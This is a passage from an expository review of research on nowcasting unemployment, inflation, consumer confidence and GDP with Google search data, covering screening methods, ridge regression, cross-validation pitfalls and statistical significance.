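| | UK | −11.5 / −12.1 | −9.9 / −10.8 |
| | Canada | −0.1 / −0.6 | +0.5 / +0.9 |
| | Germany | +8.4 / +7.1 | +7.0 / +7.0 |
| | Japan | +2.4 / +0.9 | +1.7 / +1.8 |
| Consumer prices | US | +1.5 / +1.3 | +1.3 / +0.5 |
| | UK | +2.0 / +0.8 | – |
| | Canada | +0.2 / −1.6 | – |
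| | Germany | +0.4 / −3.8 | −0.8 / −0.1 |
| | Japan | 0.0 / +0.4 | +0.2 / +1.4 |
| Consumer confidence | US | −1.6 / −0.5 | −1.3 / −2.0 |
| | UK | +0.6 / +0.5 | −0.5 / +0.6 |
| | Canada | +2.7 / +3.6 | +6.5 / +5.5 |
| | Germany | +0.7 / +0.5 | +0.1 / +0.6 |
| | Japan | +0.3 / −0.1 | +0.4 / +1.1 |

Niesert and colleagues conclude that search data help with unemployment but not with the other two targets. For unemployment, they describe gains of 1 to 5 per cent in four of the five countries when the model uses categories alone, and in three when it also uses Correlate queries. Those counts match their results for average absolute error. By RMSE, however, the forecasts clearly improve only for the US and the UK. They hardly change for Canada, and they worsen for Germany by more than they improve for the US. In Japan, categories lowered the average absolute error by about 1 per cent but raised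 the RMSE, which means the model was slightly closer in a typical month but made a few larger misses.

The US improvement is also small in practical terms. The benchmark's typical error was about 3.3 per cent of the unemployment rate, or 0.20 percentage points when the rate is 6 per cent. With categories and Correlate queries, the error would be about 0.18 points.

By RMSE, the gains were much larger out of sample than in sample, although Niesert and colleagues treat them as similar and take this as a sign that search data are robustly useful for unemployment. In sample, categories alone improved the US fit by less than 1 per cent and the British fit by 3 to 5 per cent. Estimating a model without the data it has to predict does not normally make it more accurate, so the more likely reason for the difference is that the in-sample figures average over all 154 months, while the out-of-sample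 figures cover only the last 50, when search data happened to do better.

The two right-hand columns compare hand-picked categories with the same categories plus the Correlate queries, which were chosen by correlation screening. Across both samplers, adding these queries lowered the RMSE in 11 of 26 comparisons and raised it in 15. Even for unemployment, the hand-picked categories alone produced most of the gain, and in the UK adding the screened queries reduced it.

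Canadian consumer confidence is the most striking failure. With the Hamiltonian sampler, categories and Correlate queries together cut the in-sample RMSE by 9.7 per cent, the largest in-sample gain in the study, but raised the out-of-sample RMSE by 5.5 per cent. Categories alone cut the in-sample RMSE by 4.2 per cent and raised the out-of-sample RMSE by 3.6 per cent, so a forecaster choosing between the two models by in-sample fit would have picked the one that forecast worse.

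### Counting the broken correlations

To see why the Correlate queries helped so little, Niesert and colleagues compared how strongly each US query correlated with the target during and after the estimation period. They called a query spurious if its out-of-sample correlation was less than half its in-sample correlation.

For consumer prices, 77 of the 89 queries failed this test, and for consumer confidence, 48 of 89 did. The only query that failed for unemployment was "spider solitaire", a card game that comes with many computers.

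The contrast is large and convincing for prices, but for unemployment it probably overstates how well screening worked. US unemployment fell almost without interruption from about 8 per cent in August 2012 to under 5 per cent at the end of 2016. Many search series also drift downwards, so they would have stayed highly correlated with unemployment even if they had nothing to do with jobs.

The halving rule also does a poor job of separating real predictors from false ones when series change slowly. If both the query and the target have an autocorrelation of 0.9, 50 months contain about as much information on their correlation as 5 independent observations. A query with no connection to the target but an in-sample correlation of 0.7 would then have roughly a 30 per cent chance of staying above half that value, so about 62 of 89 such queries would be expected to fail. A list made up entirely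 of false predictors could easily produce the 77 failures for prices. With 48 failures for confidence, some of the predictors may be real, but it is hard to say how many because related queries tend to survive or fail together.

How much of this applies depends on whether the correlations were between levels or changes, which is unclear from the paper. In the main text, Niesert and colleagues describe the Correlate series as "whitened", like the category series, from which they removed trends and seasonal patterns. In an appendix, they write that they left those patterns in the Correlate series because such specific queries may not have stable ones. If trends remained, shared drift could have affected both the choice of queries and the count.

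For the US unemployment queries, the forecast errors are better evidence than the count, because the benchmark already follows the falling trend. Adding the Correlate queries improved on categories alone by about 2 percentage points, which suggests that at least some of them added information.

### Do people search only about their own situation?

Niesert and colleagues suggest that searches reflect what people know about their own lives. People who expect to lose their jobs search for benefits and vacancies, using fairly predictable words. Hardly anyone can estimate the monthly change in consumer prices, and those who can have no obvious reason to search for anything in particular. Consumer confidence, in their view, is too general to produce specific searches. With so few real predictors to find and only 155 months of data, Correlate's list fills with terms that match by chance.

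This fits the difference between unemployment and prices but does not account for the differences between countries. Germans know when they lose their jobs, just as Britons do, yet search data made the German nowcasts worse. Niesert and colleagues have no immediate explanation. They observe that German unemployment, unlike that of the other four countries, fell steadily after the financial crisis, and a steady fall is easy to predict without search data. The benchmark's error was smallest in Germany, as this would suggest, but it was next smallest in the UK, where search data helped most, and largest in Japan, where search data did not lower the RMSE.

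Consumer confidence does not fit neatly either, because it is partly personal. Della Penna and Huang (2009) point out in *Constructing Consumer Sentiment Index for U.S. Using Google Searches* that the Michigan survey asks people whether they and their families are "better off or worse off financially" than a year ago. Niesert and colleagues accept that households know their own circumstances but argue that this knowledge does not lead to specific searches. In their account, therefore, whether a fact is personal matters less than whether it leads people to search for a predictable phrase.

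Della Penna and Huang found searches that seem to do this. They started from hypotheses about what makes people confident, and kept a group of searches only if it moved with consumer spending in the expected direction in US states, Canadian regions and eight other advanced economies. They dropped "Home Furnishing", for example, because it had the expected sign in the US but the wrong one elsewhere. The four groups they kept were bankruptcy, office furniture, luxury goods and energy. They added these with equal weights, so there were no coefficients to overfit. The resulting index had a correlation of 0.9 with the Michigan index and helped to predict it.

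That is encouraging for expert choice, and checking the sign in three separate datasets is a much better filter than looking for a high correlation in one. But the correlation of 0.9 is based on data from January 2004 to mid-2009, a period with only one deep slump.

A later study offers some support for the bankruptcy searches. Heikkinen and Heimonen (2025), in *Online Search Behavior and Consumer Intent*, grouped 181 Google subcategories into 16 broader ones and used them to nowcast US consumer confidence, with data that include the pandemic. Legal and governmental searches were associated with shifts in confidence. Counting Choi and Varian's unexplained "Crime & Justice" category for Australia, three studies with different methods have ended up with searches about the law. People in financial trouble may well need legal advice, but these broad categories can also include many unrelated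 searches.

The consumer price test ran from September 2012 to December 2016, when US inflation never reached 2.5 per cent. *The Inflation Attention Threshold and Inflation Surges* (2023) estimates that Americans pay little attention to inflation until it passes about 4 per cent. Buelens finds a similar pattern in the euro area, where searches for "inflation" rise faster and faster as inflation increases. People had little reason to look up inflation in those years, so the test could not show whether searches become useful when prices rise quickly.

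Briand, Marcellino and Stevanovic (2025), in *Inflation, Attention and Expectations*, tested a sample that includes such a period. They added the single search term "inflation" to a model that predicts US consumer price inflation from its own recent past. From January 2010 to March 2024, adding the term lowered the MSFE of forecasts one month ahead by 1 per cent. In the tenth of months with the highest inflation, it lowered the MSFE by 6 per cent. Neither reduction was statistically significant, and the second is based on only about 17 of the 171 months. A count of *Wall Street Journal* headlines about inflation lowered the MSFE more, by 8 per cent over the whole period and 26 per cent in the high-inflation months.

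Niesert and colleagues suggest that forecasters of prices and confidence may be better off hand-picking search terms. Hand-picking keeps out queries like "spider solitaire", but it cannot supply a signal that searches do not contain, and there is little evidence that it works for prices. The 60 categories in their own study were also hand-picked, and they did not help with either target. Niesert and colleagues also reran the US nowcasts with only 10 to 20 categories per target, which is close to what they recommend. The nowcasts of unemployment still improved, but those of prices and confidence still did not improve consistently. Della Penna and Huang's four groups make the advice more plausible for confidence, although nobody in these studies ran the same test on their index against the same benchmark.

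### What 50 nowcasts can establish

Niesert and colleagues do not report whether any of their out-of-sample gains are statistically significant. Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, worked out how large a gain has to be to be significant, which depends on how similar the two models' errors are. If both models make similar errors in the same months, the shared part of those errors cancels out when they are compared, and a small difference becomes easier to detect.

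The calculation uses a simple piece of algebra. If $x_t$ and $y_t$ are the errors of the two models, then $x_t^2 - y_t^2 = (x_t+y_t)(x_t-y_t)$. When the models are equally accurate and unbiased, the sum and the difference of their errors are therefore uncorrelated. Let $R$ be the worse model's MSFE divided by the better one's, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two sets of errors. The correlation between the sum and the difference is

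$$r = \frac{R-1}{\sqrt{(R+1)^2-4\rho^2R}}$$

With 50 forecasts and errors that are normal and independent over time, $r$ must exceed about 0.235 for the better model's advantage to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Solving for $R$ gives the gain a search model would need to reach that level.

| Correlation between the models' errors | Required fall in MSFE | Required fall in RMSE |
|---|---|---|
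| 0.50 | 34% | 19% |
| 0.90 | 19% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 14% | 7% |
| 0.98 | 9% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 7% | 3% |

These values agree with Ashley's simulations, which cover 40 and 80 forecasts. Errors that persist from month to month would generally raise the requirements.

The search model and its benchmark share a trend and a seasonal component, so their errors are probably highly correlated. The British unemployment gain of 10 to 12 per cent would be significant if that correlation were a little over 0.9. The US gain of 6 to 7 per cent with Correlate queries would need a correlation of about 0.96. At that level the German loss of 7 to 8 per cent would also be significant, so it is hard to accept the US gain as evidence for search data while dismissing the German loss as chance.

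Most of the changes for prices and confidence are smaller than 2 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero with only 50 nowcasts. Large gains for these targets are therefore unlikely in the period tested, but a gain or loss of a few per cent could easily have gone unnoticed. With 15 combinations of target and country, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false success, the chance of at least one false success is also over 50 per cent if the tests are independent.

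Choi and Varian found search data most useful for predicting unemployment claims during recessions. Niesert and colleagues plot the accumulated errors for US unemployment and find that the benchmark did noticeably worse than the model with search data during the 2008 crisis. But that crisis falls within their first estimation window, and the US had no recession between September 2012 and December 2016. More nowcasts from those calm years would not have settled whether search data help in a recession.

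## Preselection and cross-validation in nowcasts of GDP

Ferrara and Simoni (2020), in *When are Google data useful to nowcast GDP?*, nowcast quarterly GDP growth in the euro area, Germany and the US for three periods: steady growth from early 2014 to early 2016, a sharp slowdown in 2017 and 2018, and the Great Recession, from the first quarter of 2008 to the second quarter of 2009. Their test therefore covers a US recession, unlike that of Niesert and colleagues. An early draft picked search categories by their plain correlation with GDP growth. The later version, published in 2023, tests each category alongside official data and then runs a ridge regression on those that pass.

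Ferrara and Simoni use weekly indices of search volume available through the European Central Bank, not the public Google Trends series. Each index starts at a value of 1 in January 2004. There are 296 series per country, so the six countries they combine for the euro area give 1,776. They take growth over 52 weeks to remove seasonality and then difference again over 13 weeks, so the usable sample starts in March 2005. Because GDP figures come out late, they end the estimation sample two quarters before the quarter they nowcast. The nowcast for the first quarter of 2014 therefore uses about 35 past quarters.

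The official data consist of industrial production and an index of opinion surveys. In the euro area, the quarter's first survey arrives in week 5, the second in week 9, the first industrial production figure in week 11 and the last survey in week 13. Ferrara and Simoni estimate a separate equation for each of the 13 weeks, using only the data for the current quarter that are available by that week.

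### Screening with official data in the equation

The first step runs one small regression per search category. For category $j$ it is

$$Y_t = a + b_s x_{t,s} + b_h x_{t,h} + b_j x_{t,j} + e_t$$

where $Y_t$ is GDP growth, $x_{t,s}$ the survey index, $x_{t,h}$ industrial production and $x_{t,j}$ the search category. The t-statistic $t_j$ is the estimate of $b_j$ divided by its standard error. Ferrara and Simoni keep the category if $|t_j| > \lambda$ and discard it otherwise.

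Google Correlate would have ranked a category highly even if it only duplicated information in the surveys. In this preselection, such a category gets a small t-statistic because the regression already includes the surveys. But the categories are still screened by their relationship with GDP. Cross-validation is used only after the categories are chosen, to set the ridge penalty.

Ferrara and Simoni set $\lambda$ to the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\tau$, and try $\tau$ from 20 per cent down to 0.5 per cent. They interpret $\tau$ as the percentage of false positives a forecaster can tolerate. But the rule uses the absolute value of the t-statistic, so an unrelated category can pass with either a large positive or a large negative value, and the true false-positive rate is twice $\tau$. At $\tau = 5$ per cent the threshold is 1.64, and if all 1,776 euro-area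 series were irrelevant, about 178 would still pass.

| $\tau$ | Threshold $\lambda$ | Chance that an unrelated series passes | Expected number out of 1,776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.84 | 40% | 710 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 20% | 355 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 10% | 178 |
| 2.5% | 1.96 | 5% | 89 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2% | 36 |
| 0.5% | 2.58 | 1% | 18 |

These figures are averages, and the number in any one sample could be far higher or lower because related categories pass or fail together. The share of irrelevant series among those that pass can also be much larger than the pass rate. If 20 of the 1,776 series were relevant and all 20 passed at $\tau = 5$ per cent, about 176 irrelevant series would also pass, making up 90 per cent of those selected.

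The early draft, which screened on correlation alone, lists the categories selected for 2014–16. A few are plausible, such as jobs and social services in the Netherlands, but the list also includes paintball in France, scooters and mopeds in Germany, and recreational drugs in Italy. One Italian category, "Online Journals and Personal Sites", entered all 117 models (13 weekly models for each of nine quarters).

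### What the sure-screening theorem guarantees

Ferrara and Simoni prove that their first step has a property called sure screening. Let $M^*$ be the set of categories that belong in the true equation and $\hat{M}$ the set that passes the test. Under their assumptions,

$$P\left(M^* \subset \hat{M}\right) \to 1 \quad \text{as } T \to \infty$$

so with enough data, the test almost certainly keeps every real predictor. The reason is that the t-statistic of a real predictor grows with the sample. The theorem requires each real predictor's covariance with GDP growth, given the official data, to be at least of order $T^{-\kappa}$ for some $\kappa$ below one half. Its t-statistic then grows at least as fast as $T^{1/2-\kappa}$. If the threshold is a small enough multiple of $T^{1/2-\kappa}$, the t-statistic ends up above it.

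The theorem does not limit how many false predictors $\hat{M}$ contains. Keeping all 1,776 categories would satisfy it. A threshold that rises with the sample size would gradually exclude categories with no relation to GDP growth, but in practice Ferrara and Simoni take theirs from a fixed list of normal quantiles. At a fixed threshold of 1.64, about 10 per cent of irrelevant categories pass however long the sample is. An irrelevant category that correlates with a relevant one can pass more easily.

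The condition "with enough data" is also hard to meet with quarterly GDP. Suppose a category's true correlation with GDP growth is 0.3 after allowing for the official indicators. With 35 quarters, its t-statistic would be about 1.75 on average, and the category would pass a threshold of 1.64 only 54 per cent of the time. To pass 95 per cent of the time, it would need a correlation of about 0.5. The proof also assumes that the predictors are independent from one quarter to the next, which is at best approximately true of search data.

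Another of Ferrara and Simoni's results implies that false predictors matter for the accuracy of the nowcast. Their upper bound on the out-of-sample error contains the factor $\sqrt{\hat{m}+s^*}$, where $s^*$ is the number of real predictors and $\hat{m}$ is the number of false ones that passed. Their bound on the in-sample error lacks this factor.

Their simulations show the same gap between in-sample and out-of-sample error. In one case they held the sample at 100 observations and raised the number of candidate predictors from 150, of which 105 were real, to 200, of which 110 were real. With the loosest threshold, the in-sample mean squared error fell by 22 per cent while the MSFE rose by 14 per cent. With $\tau = 5$ per cent, the in-sample error fell by 3 per cent and the MSFE hardly changed. But more than half of the simulated candidates were real predictors, which is probably far from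 true of Google's categories, so the simulations give little idea of how well the method works when most candidates are irrelevant.

### Ridge regression and generalized cross-validation

With 178 survivors and 35 quarters, ordinary regression would still have no unique solution. The second step therefore applies ridge regression to the surviving categories and the official indicators together. It chooses the coefficients that minimise

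$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(Y_t - X_t'\beta\right)^2 + \alpha\sum_j \beta_j^2$$

The first term is the average squared error in the sample. The second is a penalty on large coefficients, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. For a single predictor with a variance of 1, ridge divides the ordinary regression coefficient by $1+\alpha$, so $\alpha = 1$ cuts it in half. When two categories are near-duplicates, ridge spreads the effect over both. Since ridge keeps every predictor, an irrelevant category that passes the t-test has some influence on the nowcast.

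As Ferrara and Simoni write it, the penalty also applies to the official indicators. This may be one reason why adding unfiltered search data can do so much harm. Many noisy search variables require a large $\alpha$, which also shrinks the coefficient on the surveys.

To set $\alpha$, Ferrara and Simoni minimise the generalized cross-validation (GCV) criterion:

$$\text{GCV}(\alpha) = \frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(Y_t - X_t'\hat\beta(\alpha)\right)^2}{\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{tr}\,H(\alpha)}{T}\right)^2}, \qquad H(\alpha) = \frac{1}{T}X\left(\frac{X'X}{T} + \alpha I\right)^{-1}X'$$

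The numerator is the in-sample error, which is smallest when $\alpha$ is zero. The matrix $H(\alpha)$ turns the actual values of GDP growth into the fitted ones. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal elements, is the model's effective number of coefficients. Without a penalty, the trace equals the actual number of coefficients, provided there are fewer coefficients than observations. It falls towards zero as $\alpha$ rises. The denominator therefore penalises flexible models. With 35 quarters, GCV multiplies the in-sample error by 1.36 if the model has 5 effective coefficients, and by 5.44 if it has 20. The more flexible model has the lower GCV only if its in-sample error is less than a quarter of the other's.

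The name comes from leave-one-out cross-validation, which omits one quarter, estimates the model on the rest, predicts the omitted quarter and repeats this for every quarter. Ridge regression allows a shortcut because each prediction error equals the quarter's in-sample error divided by $1 - h_{tt}$, where $h_{tt}$ is the quarter's diagonal element of $H$. GCV replaces each $h_{tt}$ with the average across all quarters.

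Ferrara and Simoni prove that, in large samples, the penalty chosen by GCV forecasts about as well as the best possible penalty. The proof assumes that observations are independent and that a new quarter follows the same process as the old ones. The second assumption is hard to believe for a quarter in which a financial crisis begins. The trace in GCV also measures only the flexibility of the ridge regression on the selected series and doesn't account for the search through 1,776 series that produced them.

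### Nowcast errors by week

The table gives the euro-area RMSEs in percentage points of quarterly growth. "Official only" starts in week 5 because the model has no official data for the current quarter before then.

| Period and model | Week 1 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 9 | Week 11 | Week 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2014–16** | | | | | | |
| All data, no preselection | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
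| All data, preselection | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Search only, preselection | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Official only | – | – | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| **2017–18** | | | | | | |
| All data, no preselection | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| All data, preselection | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Search only, preselection | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
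| Official only | – | – | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| **2008–09** | | | | | | |
| All data, no preselection | 1.46 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| All data, preselection | 1.55 | 1.62 | 1.56 | 1.63 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Search only, no preselection | 1.46 | 1.06 | 0.77 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Official only | – | – | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.64 | 1.29 |

The next table shows the RMSEs for Germany and the US in weeks 5, 9 and 13. The search-only model uses preselection in the first two periods but not in the recession.

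| Country and period | All data, no preselection | All data, preselection | Search only | Official only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2014–16 | 0.31 / 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.24 / 0.24 / 0.28 | 0.24 / 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.40 / 0.42 / 0.43 |
| Germany, 2017–18 | 0.44 / 0.50 / 0.42 | 0.38 / 0.32 / 0.29 | 0.37 / 0.32 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.62 / 0.64 |
| Germany, 2008–09 | 2.27 / 2.29 / 2.66 | 2.15 / 2.14 / 2.59 | 1.95 / 1.98 / 1.91 | 2.16 / 2.07 / 1.98 |
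| US, 2014–16 | 0.46 / 0.43 / 0.48 | 0.41 / 0.39 / 0.45 | 0.48 / 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.41 / 0.42 / 0.45 |
| US, 2017–18 | 0.28 / 0.30 / 0.21 | 0.17 / 0.10 / 0.13 | 0.32 / 0.29 / 0.28 | 0.26 / 0.36 / 0.30 |
| US, 2008–09 | 1.10 / 1.21 / 1.12 | 1.20 / 1.18 / 1.04 | 0.97 / 1.01 / 1.22 | 0.84 / 1.06 / 0.78 |

Outside the recession, preselection lowered the full model's RMSE in 75 of 78 comparisons (13 weeks, three economies and two periods). The three exceptions were all for Germany, and the differences were small. The nowcasts made in different weeks of a quarter predict the same GDP figure, so these comparisons are much weaker evidence than 78 independent tests would be, but the reductions in RMSE were often a third or more.

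The benefit of adding search data at all is less clear. In the steady euro-area period, the preselected model beat official data alone by 3 per cent in week 5 and 13 per cent in week 9, but did worse by 15 per cent in week 11 and 3 per cent in week 13. In the US, the two were also nearly level over the same years. The large gains came in 2017–18, when search data cut the euro-area error by 46 per cent in week 5 and 59 per cent in week 13. Ferrara and Simoni suggest that official series react late to a sudden slowdown and that searches react sooner.

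A simpler explanation is that the benchmark did badly in 2017–18. Euro-area growth averaged about 0.7 per cent a quarter in 2017 and 0.2 per cent from the third quarter of 2018. With hindsight, a constant forecast of 0.45 would have missed these averages by 0.25 points, whereas the model using only official data had an error of 0.48 in week 9. That model used two indicators and omitted past GDP growth. Ferrara and Simoni found in a separate check with 22 official series that the extra series improved the nowcasts in the middle of the quarter in 2017–18, though not generally in 2014–16. They also note that Götz and Knetsch, among others, found only weak gains once a model included other information.

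The first four weeks have no benchmark. The RMSEs with preselection were 0.24 to 0.29 in 2014–16, but growth hardly changed in those years, so a forecast that repeated the latest published GDP figure might have done as well. The previous quarter's surveys would also have been available for a benchmark.

Comparing the early draft with the later version shows how much the type of screening matters. The two versions report identical errors for the euro area in 2014–16 both without preselection and with official data alone, so the comparison is fairly clean. With the draft's plain correlation screening, adding search data to the official series in week 5 raised the RMSE from 0.18 to 0.24. With the later version's t-test, which allows for the official data, it lowered the RMSE slightly, to 0.17. Ferrara and Simoni concluded in the draft that the gain from search data vanished as soon as official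 data arrived, but in the later version they call the combination "generally fruitful", which is a large change given that the results cover only nine quarters and only the screening method differs.

### Why preselection failed in the recession

During the recession, the model using search data without preselection mostly had the lowest errors. For the euro area in week 5, its RMSE was 0.77, compared with 1.53 for official data alone and 1.56 for the full model with preselection. Ferrara and Simoni conclude that forecasters need not preselect during a recession, and in the early draft they suggest that a recession calls for a broader set of information.

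The evidence for this comes mainly from the euro area, where preselection raised the full model's error in all 13 weeks. Preselection lowered the error in 12 of 13 weeks in Germany and in 6 of 13 in the US. In the US, official data alone also beat every search model in weeks 5 and 13. Unlike the preselected full model, the search-only model uses neither preselection nor official data, and in Germany omitting the official data seems to have mattered more.

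The short history of the search data may also explain the euro-area result. The usable data start in 2005, so the nowcast for the first quarter of 2008 uses at most 11 quarters, and the last nowcast, for the second quarter of 2009, uses only 16. With 11 quarters, a regression with four coefficients has 7 degrees of freedom, and the normal threshold of 1.64 selects about 14 per cent of irrelevant series instead of 10, or roughly 250 of 1,776. None of those 11 quarters included the recession, so the test could only favour categories that had followed small movements in GDP during an expansion. A category about unemployment benefits might well have failed the test, whereas ridge, with all 1,776 series in the model, kept some weight on such categories.

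Six quarters are too few to tell these explanations apart. A forecaster following Ferrara and Simoni's advice to stop preselecting during recessions would also have to recognise a recession while it was happening, which is a large part of what the nowcast is for.

### Cross-validation for data in time order

With GCV, the researcher still has to choose the threshold for the t-test. The researcher could use cross-validation to set that threshold too, or to choose the categories directly, but the standard procedure needs changes for economic data. It divides the observations at random into, say, five groups called folds and holds out one at a time.

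Random folds leak information when a series changes slowly. If March is held out, there is about a 96 per cent chance that February or April is in the estimation data, and a 64 per cent chance that both are. If the target has a month-to-month autocorrelation of 0.9, predicting a month from both its neighbours leaves an error variance of 10 per cent of the target's variance. Predicting one month ahead from the past leaves 19 per cent, and predicting six months ahead leaves 72 per cent. Random folds therefore test how well a model fills gaps, which is much easier than forecasting.

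Cross-validation can favor an irrelevant search series that shares a trend with the target. If a series drifted down with unemployment from 2012 to 2016, a model that fits February and April will probably fit March too. Its cross-validation error will be low as long as the held-out months come from the same decline. Leave-one-out cross-validation has the same weakness, as does GCV, which approximates it. The problem is smaller when the model includes enough past values of the target to remove the correlation between errors over time.

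Rolling-origin cross-validation avoids the leak by keeping the data in order, as an out-of-sample test does. If the first prediction is for period $T_0+1$, the criterion for a candidate setting $m$ is

$$\text{CV}(m) = \frac{1}{T-T_0}\sum_{t=T_0+1}^{T}\left(y_t - \hat{y}_{t\mid t-h}(m)\right)^2$$

where $\hat{y}_{t\mid t-h}(m)$ uses values of the target only up to period $t-h$. The gap $h$ should match the publication delay, which for Ferrara and Simoni's GDP data means two quarters. The search series for period $t$ itself can enter the prediction, as it would in a real nowcast.

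The researcher uses the cross-validation errors to choose a setting, so the chosen setting's error will tend to understate its error on new data. A fair out-of-sample test needs later data that had no part in the choice.

With 35 quarters and $T_0 = 20$, only 15 errors are available to compare the settings, so a single unusual quarter can decide the result. In an extreme case from the early draft, Ferrara and Simoni chose how many categories to keep for 2017–18 by the nowcast error in the last quarter of the estimation sample. This respects the order of time but relies on one observation. Holding out consecutive blocks, with a gap on either side, gives more errors from the same data, although some models then use later quarters to predict earlier ones.

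### Repeating the selection inside every fold

The researcher has to repeat every step that uses the target, including the screening and the choice of threshold, inside each fold, using only that fold's estimation data. Keeping the data in time order does not help if the researcher has already used all of it to choose the search series.

To see the size of the error, suppose the target is 40 quarters of pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the 1,776 candidate search series are also noise. A benchmark that always predicts the average has an RMSE of 1, and none of them can truly improve on it.

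A careless researcher first picks the candidate with the highest correlation over all 40 quarters. That correlation is about 0.51, according to the approximation for chance correlations. The researcher then divides the data into four blocks of ten quarters, estimates the coefficient on three blocks and predicts the fourth. The chosen series predicts the held-out quarters quite well because it was chosen partly for its fit to them. The RMSE is about 0.88, an apparent gain of 12 per cent.

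A careful researcher first sets aside ten quarters and picks the best candidate using the other 30. With fewer quarters, the best chance correlation is even higher, about 0.58. But the chosen series is unrelated to the held-out quarters, so using it adds an error with a variance of $0.58^2$, or 0.34. The RMSE is $\sqrt{1.34}$, or 1.16, which is 16 per cent worse than the benchmark. Applying the same selection rule to all 40 quarters before splitting them into folds produces a 12 per cent gain instead.

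A researcher who repeats the preselection within each fold will usually get different search terms each time. This is acceptable because cross-validation here evaluates the whole procedure rather than a single list of terms. If the procedure does well, the researcher runs it again on all the data to get the list for the next forecast.

Ferrara and Simoni choose the penalty by GCV after a t-test has already used every quarter in the estimation sample to select variables. This probably makes the selected variables look more useful than they are and the chosen penalty too small. The reported RMSEs avoid this problem because they come from later quarters. The lists in the early draft also suggest that Ferrara and Simoni repeated the selection as the sample grew, since some categories enter only a few of the 117 models. But they also tried several preselection methods and favoured the one that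 performed best in their empirical analysis. If that comparison used the same nine quarters as the reported errors, they chose the method partly with hindsight.

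## Expert-chosen search terms in unemployment forecasts

In *Nowcasting with Google Trends*, Ross proposes a "backward induction method" for experts to choose search terms, because earlier researchers had no agreed technique for finding them. The expert starts with an economic event and reasons back to the searches it prompts. The term has a different meaning in game theory, where it refers to solving a game from the last move to the first.

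For unemployment, the reasoning can run as follows:

1. Start from the event that moves the target. Unemployment rises when people lose jobs and falls when they find them, and the two events lead to different searches.
2. Ask whom the event affects, and whether those people use Google.
3. Write down what they would type. Someone who expects a layoff may look up severance pay, and someone already out of work may look up benefits or vacancies.
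4. Check the search volume, since Google Trends returns zeros for rare terms.
5. Look for other meanings and other searchers. People who already have work also search for "jobs".

None of these steps uses past values of the target, so a forecaster who follows them strictly cannot overfit to the target when choosing terms. But most researchers also look at the data while choosing.

### "Redundancy" and UK unemployment

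In *Chasing Yesterday*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Strathclyde, Smith (2016) considered searches for vacancies unpromising for forecasting UK unemployment because workers in different industries use different search terms. Smith also reasoned that people with jobs search for new ones, probably more when the economy is doing well, which could offset changes in searches by the unemployed.

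Two economists at the Bank of England had earlier used the single term "JSA", short for Jobseeker's Allowance, a benefit for unemployed people looking for work. Smith objected that not all unemployed people claim it and that governments rename benefits. The government was already planning to merge this one into a new benefit, universal credit. Smith instead chose "redundancy", the British word for losing a job because the employer no longer needs it done.

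Smith then added 20 related searches that Google listed, such as "redundancy calculator" and "statutory redundancy pay", after deleting duplicates and obviously irrelevant terms. This makes the method partly root-term expansion, but the extra terms brought in few new searches. All of them except "rpo" contain the word "redundancy", so the series for "redundancy" already counts them. What they change is the weighting. If $S_{i,t}$ is the Google Trends value of term $i$ in week $t$, Smith's index is

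$$G_t = \sum_i w_{i,t} S_{i,t} = \frac{\sum_i S_{i,t}^2}{\sum_i S_{i,t}}, \qquad w_{i,t} = \frac{S_{i,t}}{\sum_j S_{j,t}}$$

With two terms at 100 and 50, the index is 83 rather than the simple average of 75. Because Google scales every series to its own maximum, a rare term at its peak gets as much weight as "redundancy" at its peak. This helps if rare terms respond early to layoffs, but random spikes in rarely searched terms can also move the index.

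For the first test, Smith predicted the three-month change in unemployment from its two previous values and one other variable, either a search series or a survey. The out-of-sample test covers the 71 months from January 2009 to November 2014. The benchmark forecast is that unemployment keeps changing at its latest observed rate.

The 21-term index reduced the RMSE by 8 per cent relative to the benchmark, as much as the best single survey, a survey of recruitment agencies about vacancies. "Redundancy" alone reduced it by 5 per cent and "JSA" by 1 per cent. But a model with only the two past values of unemployment also reduced it by 3 per cent. Compared with that model, the index lowered the error by about 5 per cent and "redundancy" by 2 per cent, while "JSA" raised it by nearly 2 per cent.

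The gains also varied over time. From 2009 to 2011, the index beat the benchmark by a statistically significant 12 per cent, although the best survey beat it by 21 per cent. From 2012 to 2014, the index beat the benchmark by only 2 per cent, and several surveys did worse than the benchmark.

"JSA" failed even though the economic reasoning for it was about as good as for "redundancy". Over the whole sample, more searches for "JSA" went with falling unemployment, contrary to expectation. When Smith re-estimated the relationship over successive three-year windows, it switched from positive to negative.

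### How long the timing advantage lasts

The monthly test does not account for how early search data arrive. UK unemployment figures come out six to seven weeks after the end of the month, and business surveys come out about a week after it. Smith therefore ran a second test with eight weekly nowcasts for each month, starting on the 8th day of that month.

The model is a mixed data sampling (MIDAS) regression, which uses weekly data to predict a monthly target without first averaging them. In its complete form it is

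$$y_t = \alpha + \beta_1 y_{t-1} + \beta_2 y_{t-2} + \sum_{k=1}^{4} \gamma_k x_k + \varepsilon_t$$

where $y_t$ is the change in unemployment and $x_1$ to $x_4$ are the four latest weekly search values at the time of the nowcast. Each week has its own coefficient, so the data determine whether the latest searches matter more than earlier ones. The past values of unemployment enter only once the statistical office has published them. In the first two weeks the model has neither, and from the third to the sixth it has only $y_{t-2}$.

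The table shows the change in RMSE relative to the no-change benchmark, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Predictor | Week 1 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
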